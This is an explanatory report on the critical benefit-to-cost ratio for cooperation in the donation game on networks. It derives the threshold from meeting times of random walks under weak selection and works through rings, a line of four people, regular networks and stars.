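# The critical benefit-to-cost ratio for cooperation on networks, and why some networks never favour cooperation

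## The donation game on a network and what "favoured" means

The critical benefit-to-cost ratio of a network, written b* or (b/c)*, comes from evolutionary game theory, the branch of mathematical biology that studies how behaviour spreads when an individual's success depends on what others do. Suppose some members of a population incur a cost c to give their neighbours a benefit b, while others receive the benefit and incur no cost. Successful individuals leave more offspring, or more people copy them. On many networks, natural selection favours the helpers once b/c exceeds b*. For a given rule of reproduction, b* depends only on who is connected to whom and how strongly. It is about 2 for a large ring in which each individual has two neighbours, and far higher for some other networks. On some networks, such as a star with one centre and many leaves, no benefit is large enough for selection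 to favour the helpers.

The helpers are *cooperators*, the others are *defectors*, and their game is the donation game. These are the payoffs to one player from one partner:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator gets** | b − c | −c |
| **Defector gets** | b | 0 |

A player earns c more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the partner does. But if b > c > 0, two cooperators earn b − c each and two defectors earn nothing, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

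In a population where everyone meets everyone, defectors earn more than cooperators. Let n of the N individuals be cooperators. A cooperator has N − 1 partners, of whom n − 1 cooperate, so its average payoff is b(n − 1)/(N − 1) − c. A defector has n cooperating partners and earns bn/(N − 1). The defector therefore earns c + b/(N − 1) more, whatever the value of n. With ten individuals, b = 5 and c = 1, the difference is about 1.56. Raising b widens the difference, because a cooperator helps all of its rivals but not itself.

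### One round on a network

Each individual occupies a *node* of the network and interacts only with individuals joined to it by an *edge*. The edge between i and j has a positive *weight* w_ij = w_ji, which measures how strongly they are tied. The weighted degree w_i of node i is the sum of the weights of its edges. If all weights are 1, w_i is the number of neighbours, called the *degree*.

Everyone plays the donation game with every neighbour and keeps the average payoff, with heavier edges counting for more. Write s_i = 1 if i cooperates and 0 if i defects, and p_ij = w_ij/w_i for the share of i's ties that go to j. The payoff is then

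f_i = −c s_i + b Σ_j p_ij s_j.

A cooperator thus incurs a total cost of c, however many neighbours it has, and receives b times the weighted share of its neighbours who cooperate. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) averages payoffs this way, as does this report. Some other work sums payoffs over neighbours instead, which matters when degrees differ.

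Payoff feeds into reproduction through the rate F_i = 1 + δf_i, where δ is the strength of selection. In *death-birth updating*, one round goes like this. A random individual dies, each with the same chance 1/N. Its neighbours compete for the empty place i, and neighbour j fills it with probability

w_ij F_j / Σ_k w_ik F_k.

The newcomer has its parent's type. The same rule can describe imitation among people, where a random person reconsiders their strategy and copies a neighbour, with more successful neighbours more likely to be copied.

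On a large ring with equal weights, six consecutive places have cooperators in places 1, 2 and 3 and defectors in places 4, 5 and 6. Let b = 5, c = 1 and δ = 0.01. If the defector in place 4 dies, the neighbours in places 3 and 5 compete to fill the gap. The cooperator in place 3 had one cooperating neighbour out of two, so its payoff was 5/2 − 1 = 1.5 and its rate is 1.015. The defector in place 5 had no cooperating neighbours, so its payoff was 0 and its rate is 1. The cooperator therefore fills the gap with probability 1.015/2.015, or 50.4%. If the cooperator in place 3 dies instead, the cooperator in place 2 had payoff 4 and the defector in place 4 had payoff 2.5, so the cooperator fills the gap with probability 1.04/2.065, also 50.4%.

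So the cooperators tend to advance, even though the cooperator in place 3 earns 1.5 and the defector beside it earns 2.5. Those two never compete with each other, because two individuals compete only when a place that borders both of them falls empty. An individual's rivals are therefore its neighbours' neighbours. On a ring, a cooperator helps its neighbours, who are not its rivals, and this is the main difference from the population where everyone meets everyone.

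In both of these deaths the cooperator's payoff exceeds its rival's by b/2 − c, which is positive when b/c > 2. A lone cooperator has no such lead because it earns −c, so the first few rounds of a takeover are unfavourable. On a large ring those rounds matter little compared with the many that follow. In 2006, Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues found in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* that selection does favour cooperation on large rings if b/c > 2.

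### Fixation and weak selection

A node changes type only when its occupant is replaced, so eventually one type holds every node. The *fixation probability* of cooperation, ρ_C, is the probability that a single cooperator placed at random among defectors eventually leads to a population of only cooperators. The corresponding probability for a single defector among cooperators is ρ_D.

The baseline for ρ_C is *neutral drift*, the case δ = 0, in which payoffs have no effect and types spread or vanish by chance. The descendants of one of the N original individuals eventually fill the population. The N chances of being that individual add up to 1, so an individual picked at random has a chance of 1/N. Selection *favours* cooperation if ρ_C > 1/N. In a population of 100, a single cooperator needs only a better than 1% chance of taking over, and even a favoured cooperator usually dies out.

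The theory takes the limit of *weak selection*, in which δ is close to zero. There the fixation probability is

ρ_C = 1/N + δK + terms of order δ² and smaller,

where K depends on the network, b and c. Selection favours cooperation when K is positive.

Another criterion is ρ_C > ρ_D, which means that cooperators invade defectors more easily than defectors invade cooperators. For the donation game the two criteria agree. Consider a lone defector among cooperators, all of whom earn b − c. The defector saves c and withholds b, so in effect it plays a donation game with cost −c and benefit −b. The constant b − c drops out because, at first order, only payoff differences affect who takes a vacant place. Since payoffs are linear in b and c, reversing both signs reverses the sign of K, so ρ_D = 1/N − δK. Allen and colleagues could therefore state the result as ρ_C > 1/N > ρ_D. In games without this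 symmetry, ρ_A > ρ_B does not determine how either probability compares with 1/N.

There are two reasons to assume weak selection. Ohtsuki and colleagues point out a biological one, that the game is only one of many factors contributing to an individual's reproductive success. The other is that the problem seems to be intractable without this assumption. Each node is in one of two states, so a network of 20 nodes has 2^20 configurations, about a million, and one of 100 nodes has about 10^30. When everyone meets everyone, only the number of cooperators matters, which leaves N + 1 cases, but an irregular network can't be simplified this way.

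In *The computational complexity of ecological and evolutionary spatial dynamics*, Ibsen-Jensen, Chatterjee and Nowak (2016) proved that, for games on networks in general, even deciding whether a newcomer's fixation probability is above zero is NP-hard. They also proved that approximating this probability is at least as hard as counting the solutions of NP problems. No algorithm can therefore do either in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but the question was still open in late November 2026, as Basu and Sabin (2026) reported in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*.

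The theorem does not quite fit the model here, in which the death comes before the birth. Ibsen-Jensen and colleagues pick the parent first, in proportion to its reproductive rate, and that rate can be zero. If the rate is always positive, as it is for small δ, a newcomer on a connected network always has some chance of taking over, and the first question becomes trivial. But they found that approximating the probability of takeover is still hard in that case. Allen and colleagues turn to weak selection because of this result, and there is little reason to think that putting the death first would make the general problem tractable.

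Weak selection avoids the difficulty because K depends only on what happens under neutral drift, where types have no effect on who replaces whom. McAvoy and Allen (2019), in *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection*, showed for a broad class of models that assuming weak selection reduces the computation needed to determine whether selection favours a trait from exponential to polynomial in N. For the donation game, it is enough to track pairs of individuals, and a network of 100 nodes has 4,950 pairs.

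The weak-selection thresholds remained highly accurate when Allen and colleagues simulated four kinds of irregular network with 100 nodes, at δ = 0.025 and c = 1. At these values, being a cooperator lowers an individual's reproductive rate by 2.5% of the baseline, a figure taken from measurements of a cooperative behaviour in yeast. Stronger selection can change the dynamics. *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (Wang, Li and Szolnoki, 2026) shows this for a related Prisoner's Dilemma on a 100-by-100 grid under death-birth updating. At a selection strength of 0.01, the population drifts quickly to a single type. At 0.1, cooperators and defectors persist together in a shifting pattern, and the share of cooperators becomes at least as natural a measure as the fixation probability.

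### Random walks and ancestry

A *random walk* on a network is a walker who moves at each step from the current node to a neighbour, with probability proportional to the weight of the edge. From i it goes to j with probability p_ij = w_ij/w_i, the same share that appears in the payoff. On a connected network, the long-run fraction of time the walker spends at node i is the *stationary weight*

π_i = w_i/W,

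where W is the sum of all the weighted degrees. Three people in a line have degrees 1, 2 and 1, so the walker spends half its time in the middle and a quarter at each end. The walk is also reversible: π_i p_ij = π_j p_ji, since both sides equal w_ij/W. A stationary walker crosses each edge equally often in the two directions.

Under neutral drift, an individual's ancestry, traced back in time, is a random walk on the network. The individual now at node i had a parent at a neighbouring node, which was node j with probability p_ij, and that parent's own parent was one step further back along the walk. The ancestries of two individuals are therefore two random walks, which first meet at their most recent common ancestor and follow the same path from then on.

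Far enough back, the ancestral walk is at node i a fraction π_i of the time, so a neutral mutant that arises at i takes over with probability π_i. In the line of three, a mutant in the middle takes over half the time and one at an end a quarter of the time. All three individuals die equally often, but the one in the middle supplies the replacement whenever an individual at either end dies. The average over the three positions is 1/3, which equals 1/N, as it must for a neutral mutant.

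Random walks also determine which individuals are likely to be of the same type. If a single cooperator appears among defectors, two individuals can both be cooperators later only if their ancestral lines, traced back in time, meet by the time they reach that first cooperator. These lines are random walks, and pairs whose walks meet sooner tend to be of the same type for longer. This matters because each individual competes with those two steps away. Allen and colleagues show that, at first order in δ, selection changes the expected π-weighted number of individual i's offspring, net of its own death, by δπ_i times the difference between i's payoff and the average payoff at the end of a two-step walk from i. Whether selection favours cooperation therefore depends on how often cooperators have cooperating neighbours, compared with individuals two steps away from them, and this is determined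 by when random walks meet.

### From simulations to an exact answer

The subject began in 1992, when Martin Nowak and Robert May simulated the Prisoner's Dilemma on a grid. Players interacted only with their neighbours and copied the more successful ones, and cooperation survived. In their review of later work, Wang and colleagues describe many surprising simulation results that were hard to explain.

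In 2006, Ohtsuki and colleagues derived the first simple rule, which is that selection favours cooperation under death-birth updating if b/c > k, where k is the average number of neighbours. They used *pair approximation*, a method that tracks how often cooperators sit next to cooperators and ignores any pattern larger than a pair. The derivation assumes that every node has the same degree and that the population is much larger than k. Their simulations, with a million runs for each data point, agreed well with the rule on networks of that kind, but less well where degrees varied, especially at an average degree of 10. In the simulations, b/c > k appeared to be necessary but not sufficient.

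The first proof was for regular networks, in which all degrees are equal. *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs* (2011) used random walks that merge when they meet, and proved that for any fixed b, c and k with b/c > k, selection favours cooperation on every k-regular network above some size. For networks with unequal degrees, which include nearly all real ones, there were still only simulations, approximations and a few special cases. In 2017, Allen and colleagues published a formula in *Nature* that gives b* exactly, under weak selection, for any connected network with any weights. It uses the average times that pairs of random walks take to meet.

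Those times are the solution of a system of linear equations, one for each pair of nodes. Solving it used to take a lot of computation for networks of more than a few hundred nodes, and Wang and colleagues estimated that a network of a thousand nodes would need more memory than a personal laptop has. McAvoy (2026) has since presented an algorithm, in *Meeting times on graphs in near-cubic time*, that handled a Facebook friendship network of 2,312 people in three minutes on a laptop, and a random network of 4,000 nodes in 26 minutes, using about two gigabytes of memory.

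## How meeting times of random walks give the threshold

In *A most cooperative network*, a short account of how the exact formula was discovered, Benjamin Allen recalls being one of many people who thought the problem was intractable for networks with unequal degrees. Allen and colleagues then found "almost by accident" that tracing ancestry back as random walks solves it when selection is weak.

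The derivation by Allen and colleagues follows a single number, the weighted share of cooperators,

S = Σ_i π_i s_i,

in which a cooperator at place i counts with its stationary weight π_i. S is 0 when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates. If all degrees are equal, S is simply the fraction of cooperators. Otherwise a cooperator with many ties counts for more than one with few.

### Without selection, the weighted share is constant on average

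Suppose that δ = 0, so that payoffs have no effect, and that the individual at place j dies. Neighbour i fills the place with probability w_ij/w_j = p_ji, so the newcomer is a cooperator with probability Σ_i p_ji s_i. On average, S changes by π_j(Σ_i p_ji s_i − s_j). All N individuals are equally likely to die, so the expected change in one round is

(1/N) [Σ_j π_j Σ_i p_ji s_i − Σ_j π_j s_j].

Because the walk is reversible, π_j p_ji = π_i p_ij. The double sum therefore equals Σ_i π_i s_i Σ_j p_ij. The shares p_ij of i's ties add up to 1, so this is Σ_i π_i s_i. The two sums cancel, so S does not change on average.

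The number of cooperators doesn't have this property. Suppose three people stand in a line, with a lone cooperator in the middle. With probability 1/3 the cooperator dies and a defector replaces it. With probability 2/3 someone at an end dies, and the cooperator, as their only neighbour, fills the place. The expected number of cooperators after one round is 2/3 × 2 = 4/3, up from 1, even though nothing favours cooperation. The weighted share starts at 1/2. It becomes 0 with probability 1/3 and 3/4 with probability 2/3, so its expected value is still 1/2.

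S eventually reaches 0 or 1 and stays there. Its expected value never changes, so the probability that it ends at 1 equals its starting value. For a lone cooperator at place i, this value is π_i, which agrees with the ancestry argument. S is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. Allen and McAvoy used the same idea to prove the result for a much wider class of populations in *A mathematical formalism for natural selection with arbitrary spatial and genetic structure* (2018). Biologists call a weight like π_i a *reproductive value*, which McAvoy and Allen describe as a place's expected contribution to the future gene pool without selection.

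### Weak selection adds a small drift

With selection, neighbour i fills the vacant place j with probability

w_ij F_i / Σ_k w_kj F_k = p_ji (1 + δf_i) / (1 + δ Σ_k p_jk f_k).

To first order in δ, this is

p_ji [1 + δ(f_i − Σ_k p_jk f_k)].

Neighbour i does better than under neutral drift if its payoff exceeds the average payoff of all those competing for the place. To find the effect on S, we multiply by π_j and s_i and add over all places. Reversibility works as before, and the expected change in S in one round is

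(δ/N) Σ_i π_i s_i (f_i − f_i^(2)),

where f_i^(2) is the average payoff at the end of a two-step walk from i. One step leads from i to the vacant place j, and the other from j to a competitor k. The walk may also return to i, because i is one of the competitors for every place it borders.

We can check this on the ring from the earlier example, with b = 5, c = 1 and δ = 0.01. Suppose the only cooperators are at places 1, 2 and 3. They earn 1.5, 4 and 1.5, the two defectors next to them earn 2.5 each, and all others earn nothing. A two-step walk on a ring returns to its start half the time and otherwise ends two places to the left or right, with equal probability. For the middle cooperator, the two-step average is 4/2 + 2.5/4 + 2.5/4 = 3.25, so its lead is 0.75. For each of the other two, the average is 1.5/2 + 1.5/4 = 1.125, so the lead is 0.375. The leads add up to 1.5, so the number of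 cooperators should grow by δ × 1.5/N = 0.015/N per round on average. The exact replacement probabilities give 0.0147/N. The difference is of order δ², which the theory leaves out.

The next step is to insert the payoff f_i = −c s_i + b Σ_j p_ij s_j. The drift then consists of four averages of products s_i s_j, where i and j are the two ends of a walk that begins at a place chosen with probability π_i:

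- A cooperator's own cost involves a walk of length 0.
- The benefit that it receives from a neighbour involves a walk of length 1.
- The cost to a rival, two steps away, involves a walk of length 2.
- The benefit to that rival from one of its neighbours involves a walk of length 3.

The product s_i s_j is 1 if i and j both cooperate and 0 otherwise. It equals (s_i + s_j − x_ij)/2, where x_ij is 1 if i and j have different types and 0 otherwise. Both ends of the walk follow the stationary distribution, so s_i and s_j each average S for a walk of any length. Let d_n be the probability that the two ends of an n-step walk have different types. The average of s_i s_j is then S − d_n/2.

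A cooperator's side of the comparison is −cS + b(S − d_1/2), since a place never differs from itself and d_0 = 0. Its rival's side is −c(S − d_2/2) + b(S − d_3/2). Subtracting one from the other removes S, and the expected change in S per round is

(δ/2N) [−c d_2 + b(d_3 − d_1)].

Cooperators are at a disadvantage against rival defectors, who don't pay the cost. The benefit helps cooperators only if their own neighbours cooperate more often than their rivals' neighbours do.

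The fixation probability of cooperation is the starting value of S, which averages 1/N, plus the sum of the expected changes in S over all rounds. Each change contains a factor δ, so we can calculate d_1, d_2 and d_3 as if there were no selection, with an error of only order δ². Using this approximation in a sum over infinitely many rounds needs a proof. Allen and colleagues rely on one that Yu-Ting Chen, a member of the group, had published earlier for a class of models that includes death-birth updating.

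### Time spent with different types is a meeting time

The remaining step is to find how long, without selection, two places i and j have different types. Suppose the process starts with one cooperator at a random place, and we trace the ancestry of the individuals at i and j back to the start from some later round. If the two lines of ancestry meet, both individuals descend from the same founder and have the same type. If the lines don't meet, the individuals descend from founders at two different places, and their types differ only if the original cooperator was at one of those places, which has probability 2/N.

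Each round, one of the N places receives a new occupant, so a given line of ancestry moves with probability 1/N. One of the two lines moves with probability 2/N, so a move happens every N/2 rounds on average. If the two walks need τ_ij moves to meet on average, they need Nτ_ij/2 rounds. Multiplying this by 2/N gives τ_ij, the expected number of rounds in which i and j have different types.

The meeting time is thus also a measure of how long two places disagree. The meeting times satisfy

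τ_ij = 1 + ½ Σ_k p_ik τ_kj + ½ Σ_k p_jk τ_ik for i ≠ j, and τ_ii = 0.

The 1 counts the next move. With probability ½ the walker at i moves to a neighbour k, after which the walkers need τ_kj more moves on average. With probability ½ the walker at j moves instead. On a connected network, these equations have exactly one solution.

McAvoy stresses that only one walker moves at a time, which his faster algorithm requires. In the evolutionary model, this is because only one individual dies per round. If both walkers moved at every step, two that started at neighbouring places on a line would always be an odd number of places apart and would never meet.

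### The condition and the threshold

Let p_ij^(n) be the probability that an n-step walk from i ends at j. The average meeting time between the two ends of such a walk, begun from the stationary distribution, is

t_n = Σ_i Σ_j π_i p_ij^(n) τ_ij.

This is also the sum of d_n over all rounds. Adding up the drift therefore gives the fixation probability that Allen and colleagues derived:

ρ_C = 1/N + (δ/2N) [−c t_2 + b(t_3 − t_1)] + terms of order δ² and smaller.

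Selection favours cooperation exactly if

−c t_2 + b(t_3 − t_1) > 0.

If t_3 is greater than t_1, we can divide by t_3 − t_1 and find the threshold

b* = t_2 / (t_3 − t_1).

Some models use e^(δf_i) instead of 1 + δf_i as the reproductive rate. The two agree to first order in δ, so they give the same threshold.

Allen and colleagues also explain the condition in a more intuitive way. Let T be the expected number of rounds until one type has taken over. The ends of an n-step walk then have the same type for T − t_n rounds, and the condition reads

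−cT + b(T − t_1) > −c(T − t_2) + b(T − t_3).

The left side is a cooperator's payoff over the whole history. The cooperator always pays c, and receives b while its neighbour is also a cooperator. The right side is the payoff of someone two steps away, who pays c while sharing the cooperator's type and receives b while a neighbour of its own, three steps from the cooperator, shares that type. T appears equally on both sides and cancels. T − t_n also includes rounds in which both individuals defect, but this doesn't affect the comparison. The expected number of rounds in which both cooperate is a constant minus t_n/2, so T − t_n is twice that number plus another constant. These constants don't depend on n, so they cancel, and the factor of 2 is the same on both sides.

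Selection can favour cooperation only if t_3 − t_1 is positive. If it is zero, as on a star, no benefit is large enough. If it is negative, b* is also negative, and selection can favour only spite. Allen and colleagues prove that b* is greater than 1 or less than −1 on networks of three or more nodes, so selection never favours help whose cost exceeds its benefit.

### Remeeting times

The averages t_1, t_2 and t_3 still involve every pair of places. A second set of times, one for each place, makes the formula shorter and easier to interpret. Let two walkers start together at i, and let τ_i be the expected number of moves until they are together again. One of them must first move to a neighbour j, after which they need τ_ij more moves, so

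τ_i = 1 + Σ_j p_ij τ_ij.

τ_ij is also the number of rounds in which i and j have different types, so τ_i is one more than the expected number of rounds in which the occupant of i has a different type from a random neighbour.

To connect these times to t_n, put two walkers at the ends of an n-step walk and let one of them move. The path between them is now a walk of n + 1 steps, whichever end has moved. If the walkers were always apart before the move, t_n would equal 1 + t_{n+1}. But with probability p_ii^(n) a walk from i ends where it began. The walkers are then already together and need no more moves, whereas the calculation has given them τ_i moves. Subtracting this excess gives t_n = 1 + t_{n+1} − Σ_i π_i p_ii^(n) τ_i, or

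t_{n+1} = t_n + Σ_i π_i p_ii^(n) τ_i − 1.

The recurrence starts from t_0 = 0. A walk of no steps is always at its start, so p_ii^(0) = 1. If no place has a tie to itself, a one-step walk never ends at its start, so p_ii^(1) = 0. After two steps the walk is back with probability p_i = Σ_j p_ij p_ji. Hence

t_1 = Σ_i π_i τ_i − 1,

t_2 = Σ_i π_i τ_i − 2,

t_3 = Σ_i π_i τ_i + Σ_i π_i τ_i p_i − 3.

The difference t_3 − t_1 is Σ_i π_i τ_i p_i − 2, and the threshold becomes

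b* = (Σ_i π_i τ_i − 2) / (Σ_i π_i τ_i p_i − 2).

The sums in the numerator and denominator differ only in the return probabilities p_i. Suppose individual i picks a neighbour with probability proportional to the weight of their tie, and that neighbour then picks one of its own neighbours in the same way. The probability that it picks i is p_i. If all edges have equal weight, p_i is the average of 1/degree over i's neighbours. For example, a person whose only friend has 100 friends has p_i = 1/100, while a person whose friends have no other friends has p_i = 1, however many friends that person has.

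The recurrence also provides a check on any calculation of remeeting times. After many steps, the probability of being back at i is close to π_i. (On networks where the walk can return only after an even number of steps, this holds for the average of even and odd steps.) The values of t_n stay bounded, so the average change from one n to the next must tend to zero, and therefore

Σ_i π_i² τ_i = 1.

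The same identity follows from Kac's formula, a general result about random processes. If two walkers keep moving independently after they meet, then in the long run they are together at place i for a fraction π_i² of the time. The fraction of time they are together, multiplied by the average time between meetings, is 1.

On a network where every π_i is 1/N, the identity means that the remeeting times average N. They need not all equal N, even if every place also divides its ties in the same way, although Allen and colleagues write that they do. McAvoy points out that a quantity in the faster algorithm varies from place to place on the Frucht graph, where everyone has three neighbours but no two places have an equivalent position. For meeting times, this quantity is −τ_i. The threshold is unaffected, because p_i is the same everywhere on such a network and only the average of the remeeting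 times matters.

### Four people in a line

Four people stand in a line, numbered 1 to 4, and each has ties of weight 1 to their neighbours. The degrees are 1, 2, 2 and 1, so the stationary weights are 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6. There are six pairs, but the line is symmetric, so τ_12 = τ_34 and τ_13 = τ_24, which leaves four unknown meeting times.

For walkers at 1 and 2, half the time the walker at 1 moves and they meet. Otherwise the walker at 2 moves, either to 1, where they meet, or to 3. The other pairs work in the same way, and the equations are

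τ_12 = 1 + τ_13/4,

τ_23 = 1 + τ_13/2,

τ_13 = 1 + τ_23/2 + τ_12/4 + τ_14/4,

τ_14 = 1 + τ_13.

Substituting the other three equations into the one for τ_13 gives τ_13 = 2 + (9/16)τ_13, so τ_13 = 32/7. Then τ_12 = 15/7, τ_23 = 23/7 and τ_14 = 39/7.

The remeeting time is 1 + τ_12 = 22/7 at either end and 1 + (τ_12 + τ_23)/2 = 26/7 at either middle place. These values pass the check, since 2 × (1/36) × 22/7 + 2 × (1/9) × 26/7 = 44/252 + 208/252 = 1.

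A two-step walk from an end goes to the neighbouring middle place and returns half the time, so p_1 = 1/2. From place 2, the walk goes to the end half the time and always returns, or to place 3 and returns half the time, so p_2 = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. The two sums are

Σ_i π_i τ_i = 22/21 + 52/21 = 74/21,

Σ_i π_i τ_i p_i = 11/21 + 39/21 = 50/21.

Subtracting 2 from each leaves 32/21 and 8/21, so b* = 32/8 = 4. In terms of average meeting times, t_1 = 53/21, t_2 = 32/21 and t_3 = 61/21, which gives the same threshold. The fixation probability is

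ρ_C = 1/4 + δ(b − 4c)/21,

to first order. With b = 5, c = 1 and δ = 0.01 it is about 25.05%, compared with 25% without selection.

This network is small enough that we can confirm the answer without meeting times, by following every state the population can pass through. Starting from one cooperator at a random place, four kinds of arrangement of the two types can occur before one type takes over. The table shows the average total number of rounds the population spends in each kind without selection, and the corresponding drift, −c d_2 + b(d_3 − d_1). Multiplying the drift by δ/2N = δ/8 gives the change in S.

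| Division between the types | Expected rounds | Drift (× δ/8) |
|---|---|---|
| One person at an end against the other three | 22/7 | −c/6 |
| One person in the middle against the other three | 6/7 | −c/6 |
| Places 1 and 2 against places 3 and 4 | 17/7 | (b − 2c)/6 |
| The two in the middle against the two at the ends | 1/7 | −(b + 2c)/6 |

Multiplying rounds by drift and summing gives (8b − 32c)/21, so the threshold is again 4. The table also shows why this is higher than the threshold of 2 on a large ring. When the line divides into two neighbouring pairs, cooperators gain if b/c > 2, just as a block of cooperators does on a ring. But the line is divided this way in only 17 of every 46 rounds. In most of the others, one person differs from everyone else, and the benefit has no effect on the drift while the cost still works against cooperation. The benefit must therefore be large enough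 to offset the cost in those rounds too.

### Large networks and the return probability

On a large network the two 2s in the formula often cease to matter, and the threshold approaches

b* → 1/p̄, where p̄ = Σ_i π_i τ_i p_i / Σ_i π_i τ_i.

This p̄ averages the return probabilities, weighting place i by π_i τ_i. A place has more weight if it has many ties, and if its occupant is often of a different type from its neighbours. Allen and colleagues conclude from the limit that cooperation does best where pairs of individuals have strong ties to each other.

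Suppose everyone in a large population spends 90% of their time with one partner and 1% with each of ten others. Then p_i = 0.9² + 10 × 0.01² = 0.811 for everyone, and b* is close to 1/0.811 = 1.23. If they divided their time equally among all eleven, p_i would be 1/11 and b* would be close to 11. With k equal ties per person, p_i is 1/k, so the large-population limit gives the rule b/c > k that Ohtsuki and colleagues found by approximation.

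The limit needs a condition, which comes from the check Σ_i π_i² τ_i = 1. We can write each term π_i² τ_i as (π_i/p_i) × π_i τ_i p_i. Replacing every ratio π_i/p_i by the largest one, M, can only increase the sum, so

1 ≤ M Σ_i π_i τ_i p_i.

The sum in the denominator of b* is therefore at least 1/M. If M, the largest value of π_i/p_i, tends to zero as the network grows, this sum grows without bound. So does Σ_i π_i τ_i, which is at least as large because no p_i exceeds 1. Subtracting 2 from each sum then has no effect on their ratio in the limit.

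A long line meets the condition. Each π_i is at most 1/(N − 1) and each p_i is at least 1/2, so π_i/p_i is at most 2/(N − 1). All return probabilities are 1/2 except at the two places next to the ends, so the threshold approaches 2, as it does on a ring. With only four people, the estimate 1/p̄ is 74/50 = 1.48, far below the true threshold of 4.

The condition can fail in two ways. On a star, the centre has half of the total weight however many leaves there are, and its return probability is 1, so the ratio there is always 1/2. When everyone is tied to everyone else, no individual has a large share of the weight, but returns are rare. The ratio tends to 1 because π_i = 1/N and p_i = 1/(N − 1). In both cases the 2s matter at any size, and 1/p̄ doesn't give the threshold.

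On some networks the degrees vary but every place has the same total weight, for instance because everyone spends the same amount of time with others but divides it differently. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, call 1/p̄ the effective degree of such a network. Since all the π_i are equal, each place's weight in the average is its remeeting time, and the effective degree must lie between the smallest and largest values of 1/p_i. They compared the effective degree with simpler averages on two kinds of random networks with this property. The reciprocal of the unweighted average of the p_i was almost always the best estimate, so the remeeting times seem to have had little influence on these networks.

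### Notation in other papers

The same symbols and terms have different meanings in different papers. In Meng and Masuda (2022), *Perturbation theory for evolution of cooperation on networks*, τ_k is the average that Allen and colleagues call t_k, and t_ij is the meeting time. For the line of four, τ_2 is 32/21 in Meng and Masuda's notation and 26/7 in Allen and colleagues'. Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues (2018), in *Conjoining uncooperative societies facilitates evolution of cooperation*, define the remeeting time correctly, but later in the same passage they also use "remeeting time" for walkers that start at different places.

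| | Meeting time | Remeeting time | Average for an n-step walk | Selection strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen and colleagues, main text | τ_ij | τ_i | t_n | δ |
| Allen and colleagues, appendices | τ_ij | τ_ii⁺ | τ^(n) | δ |
| Meng and Masuda | t_ij | not used | τ_n | η |
| Fotouhi and colleagues | τ_xy | τ_x | not used | δ |

Wang and colleagues use τ_ij for the expected product of the types of individuals i and j, which is higher for pairs that are more often both cooperators. It therefore tends to be large when the pair's meeting time is small. They also use π_i for an individual's payoff, not for the stationary weight.

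*Evolution of Cooperation on Stochastic Block Models* (Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues, 2018) derives the threshold again, in discrete time and for edges of equal weight, by following the total degree of all cooperators, which is S multiplied by the sum of all degrees. Its formula for the fixation probability has a misprint that swaps b and c. As printed, the formula implies that on many networks cooperation becomes more likely to spread as its cost rises. The paper's later formula for b* is correct and agrees with the one above.

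## Regular networks, the complete network and the sign of the threshold

Finding b* usually requires solving for the meeting times of every pair. On a *regular* network, where everyone has k neighbours and all ties have the same weight, b* depends only on k and the population size N.

On such a network every π_i is 1/N and every p_i is 1/k, so the remeeting times average N and only this average affects the threshold. If the network looks the same from every place, as a ring does, symmetry makes each τ_i equal to N. Either way, the threshold is

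b* = (N − 2)/(N/k − 2) = k(N − 2)/(N − 2k).

Without this symmetry, remeeting times can differ. Suppose that three people are each tied to the same four others but not to one another, and that the four are also tied to each other in two separate pairs. All seven people have four neighbours, but the three and the four are in different positions. The meeting-time equations give a remeeting time of 191/27 (about 7.07) for each of the three and 125/18 (about 6.94) for each of the four. The average is exactly 7, and b* = 5/(7/4 − 2) = −20.

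Taylor, Day and Wild derived the formula for one highly symmetric class of regular networks, as Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016) recount in *Fixation probabilities for any configuration of two strategies on regular graphs*. Allen and Nowak (2014), in *Games on graphs*, proved it for all networks that look the same from every place, including weighted ones. Yu-Ting Chen's *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs* had by then extended it to every regular network and to any number of initial cooperators. If n cooperators start at random places, selection raises their chance of taking over above the neutral n/N under the same condition, and the size of the effect is proportional to n(N − n).

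Chen's proof relies on the claim that a random walk on a regular network takes as long, on average, to get from x to y as from y to x. This is false for the seven-person network, where a walk from one of the three to a given member of the four takes 92/15 steps on average and the reverse walk takes 6. The theorem is still correct, because the argument from the average remeeting time doesn't depend on this claim.

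### How fast the rule b/c > k takes hold

The formula can also be written as

b* = k + 2k(k − 1)/(N − 2k).

If k stays fixed while N grows, the second term shrinks to zero, leaving the rule b/c > k. In a finite population with N > 2k, the threshold is higher than k. On a ring, where k = 2, the threshold is 6 for five people, 2.67 for ten and 2.04 for a hundred. On a square grid whose opposite edges join, so that everyone has four neighbours, it is 28 for a 3-by-3 grid, 7 for 4-by-4, 4.26 for 10-by-10 and 4.002 for 100-by-100.

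The threshold is within 10% of k only when the population has at least 22k − 20 members. That is 24 people on a ring, 200 if everyone has ten neighbours, and 2,180 if everyone has a hundred.

### Half the population

On a regular network the average meeting times are t_1 = N − 1, t_2 = N − 2 and t_3 = N + N/k − 3. The difference t_3 − t_1 = N/k − 2 determines whether a benefit helps cooperators. It is positive if N > 2k, zero if N = 2k and negative if N < 2k. The table shows what happens as ten people gain more neighbours.

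| Neighbours, k | t_3 − t_1 = N/k − 2 | b* | Selection can favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2.67 | cooperation |
| 3 | 1.33 | 6 | cooperation |
| 4 | 0.5 | 16 | cooperation |
| 5 | 0 | infinite | neither |
| 6 | −0.33 | −24 | spite |
| 7 | −0.57 | −14 | spite |
| 8 | −0.75 | −10.67 | spite |
| 9 | −0.89 | −9 | spite |

When the threshold b* is negative, selection can favour spite, in which an individual gives up c to make its partner lose h = −b. This happens if h/c is larger than |b*|. With six neighbours each, h must be more than 24 times c, and with nine neighbours more than 9 times. Additional ties therefore raise the ratio needed for cooperation until no ratio is enough, and then lower the ratio needed for spite. Although b* jumps from large positive to large negative values, its reciprocal 1/b* falls steadily from 0.375 to −0.111 as ties are added.

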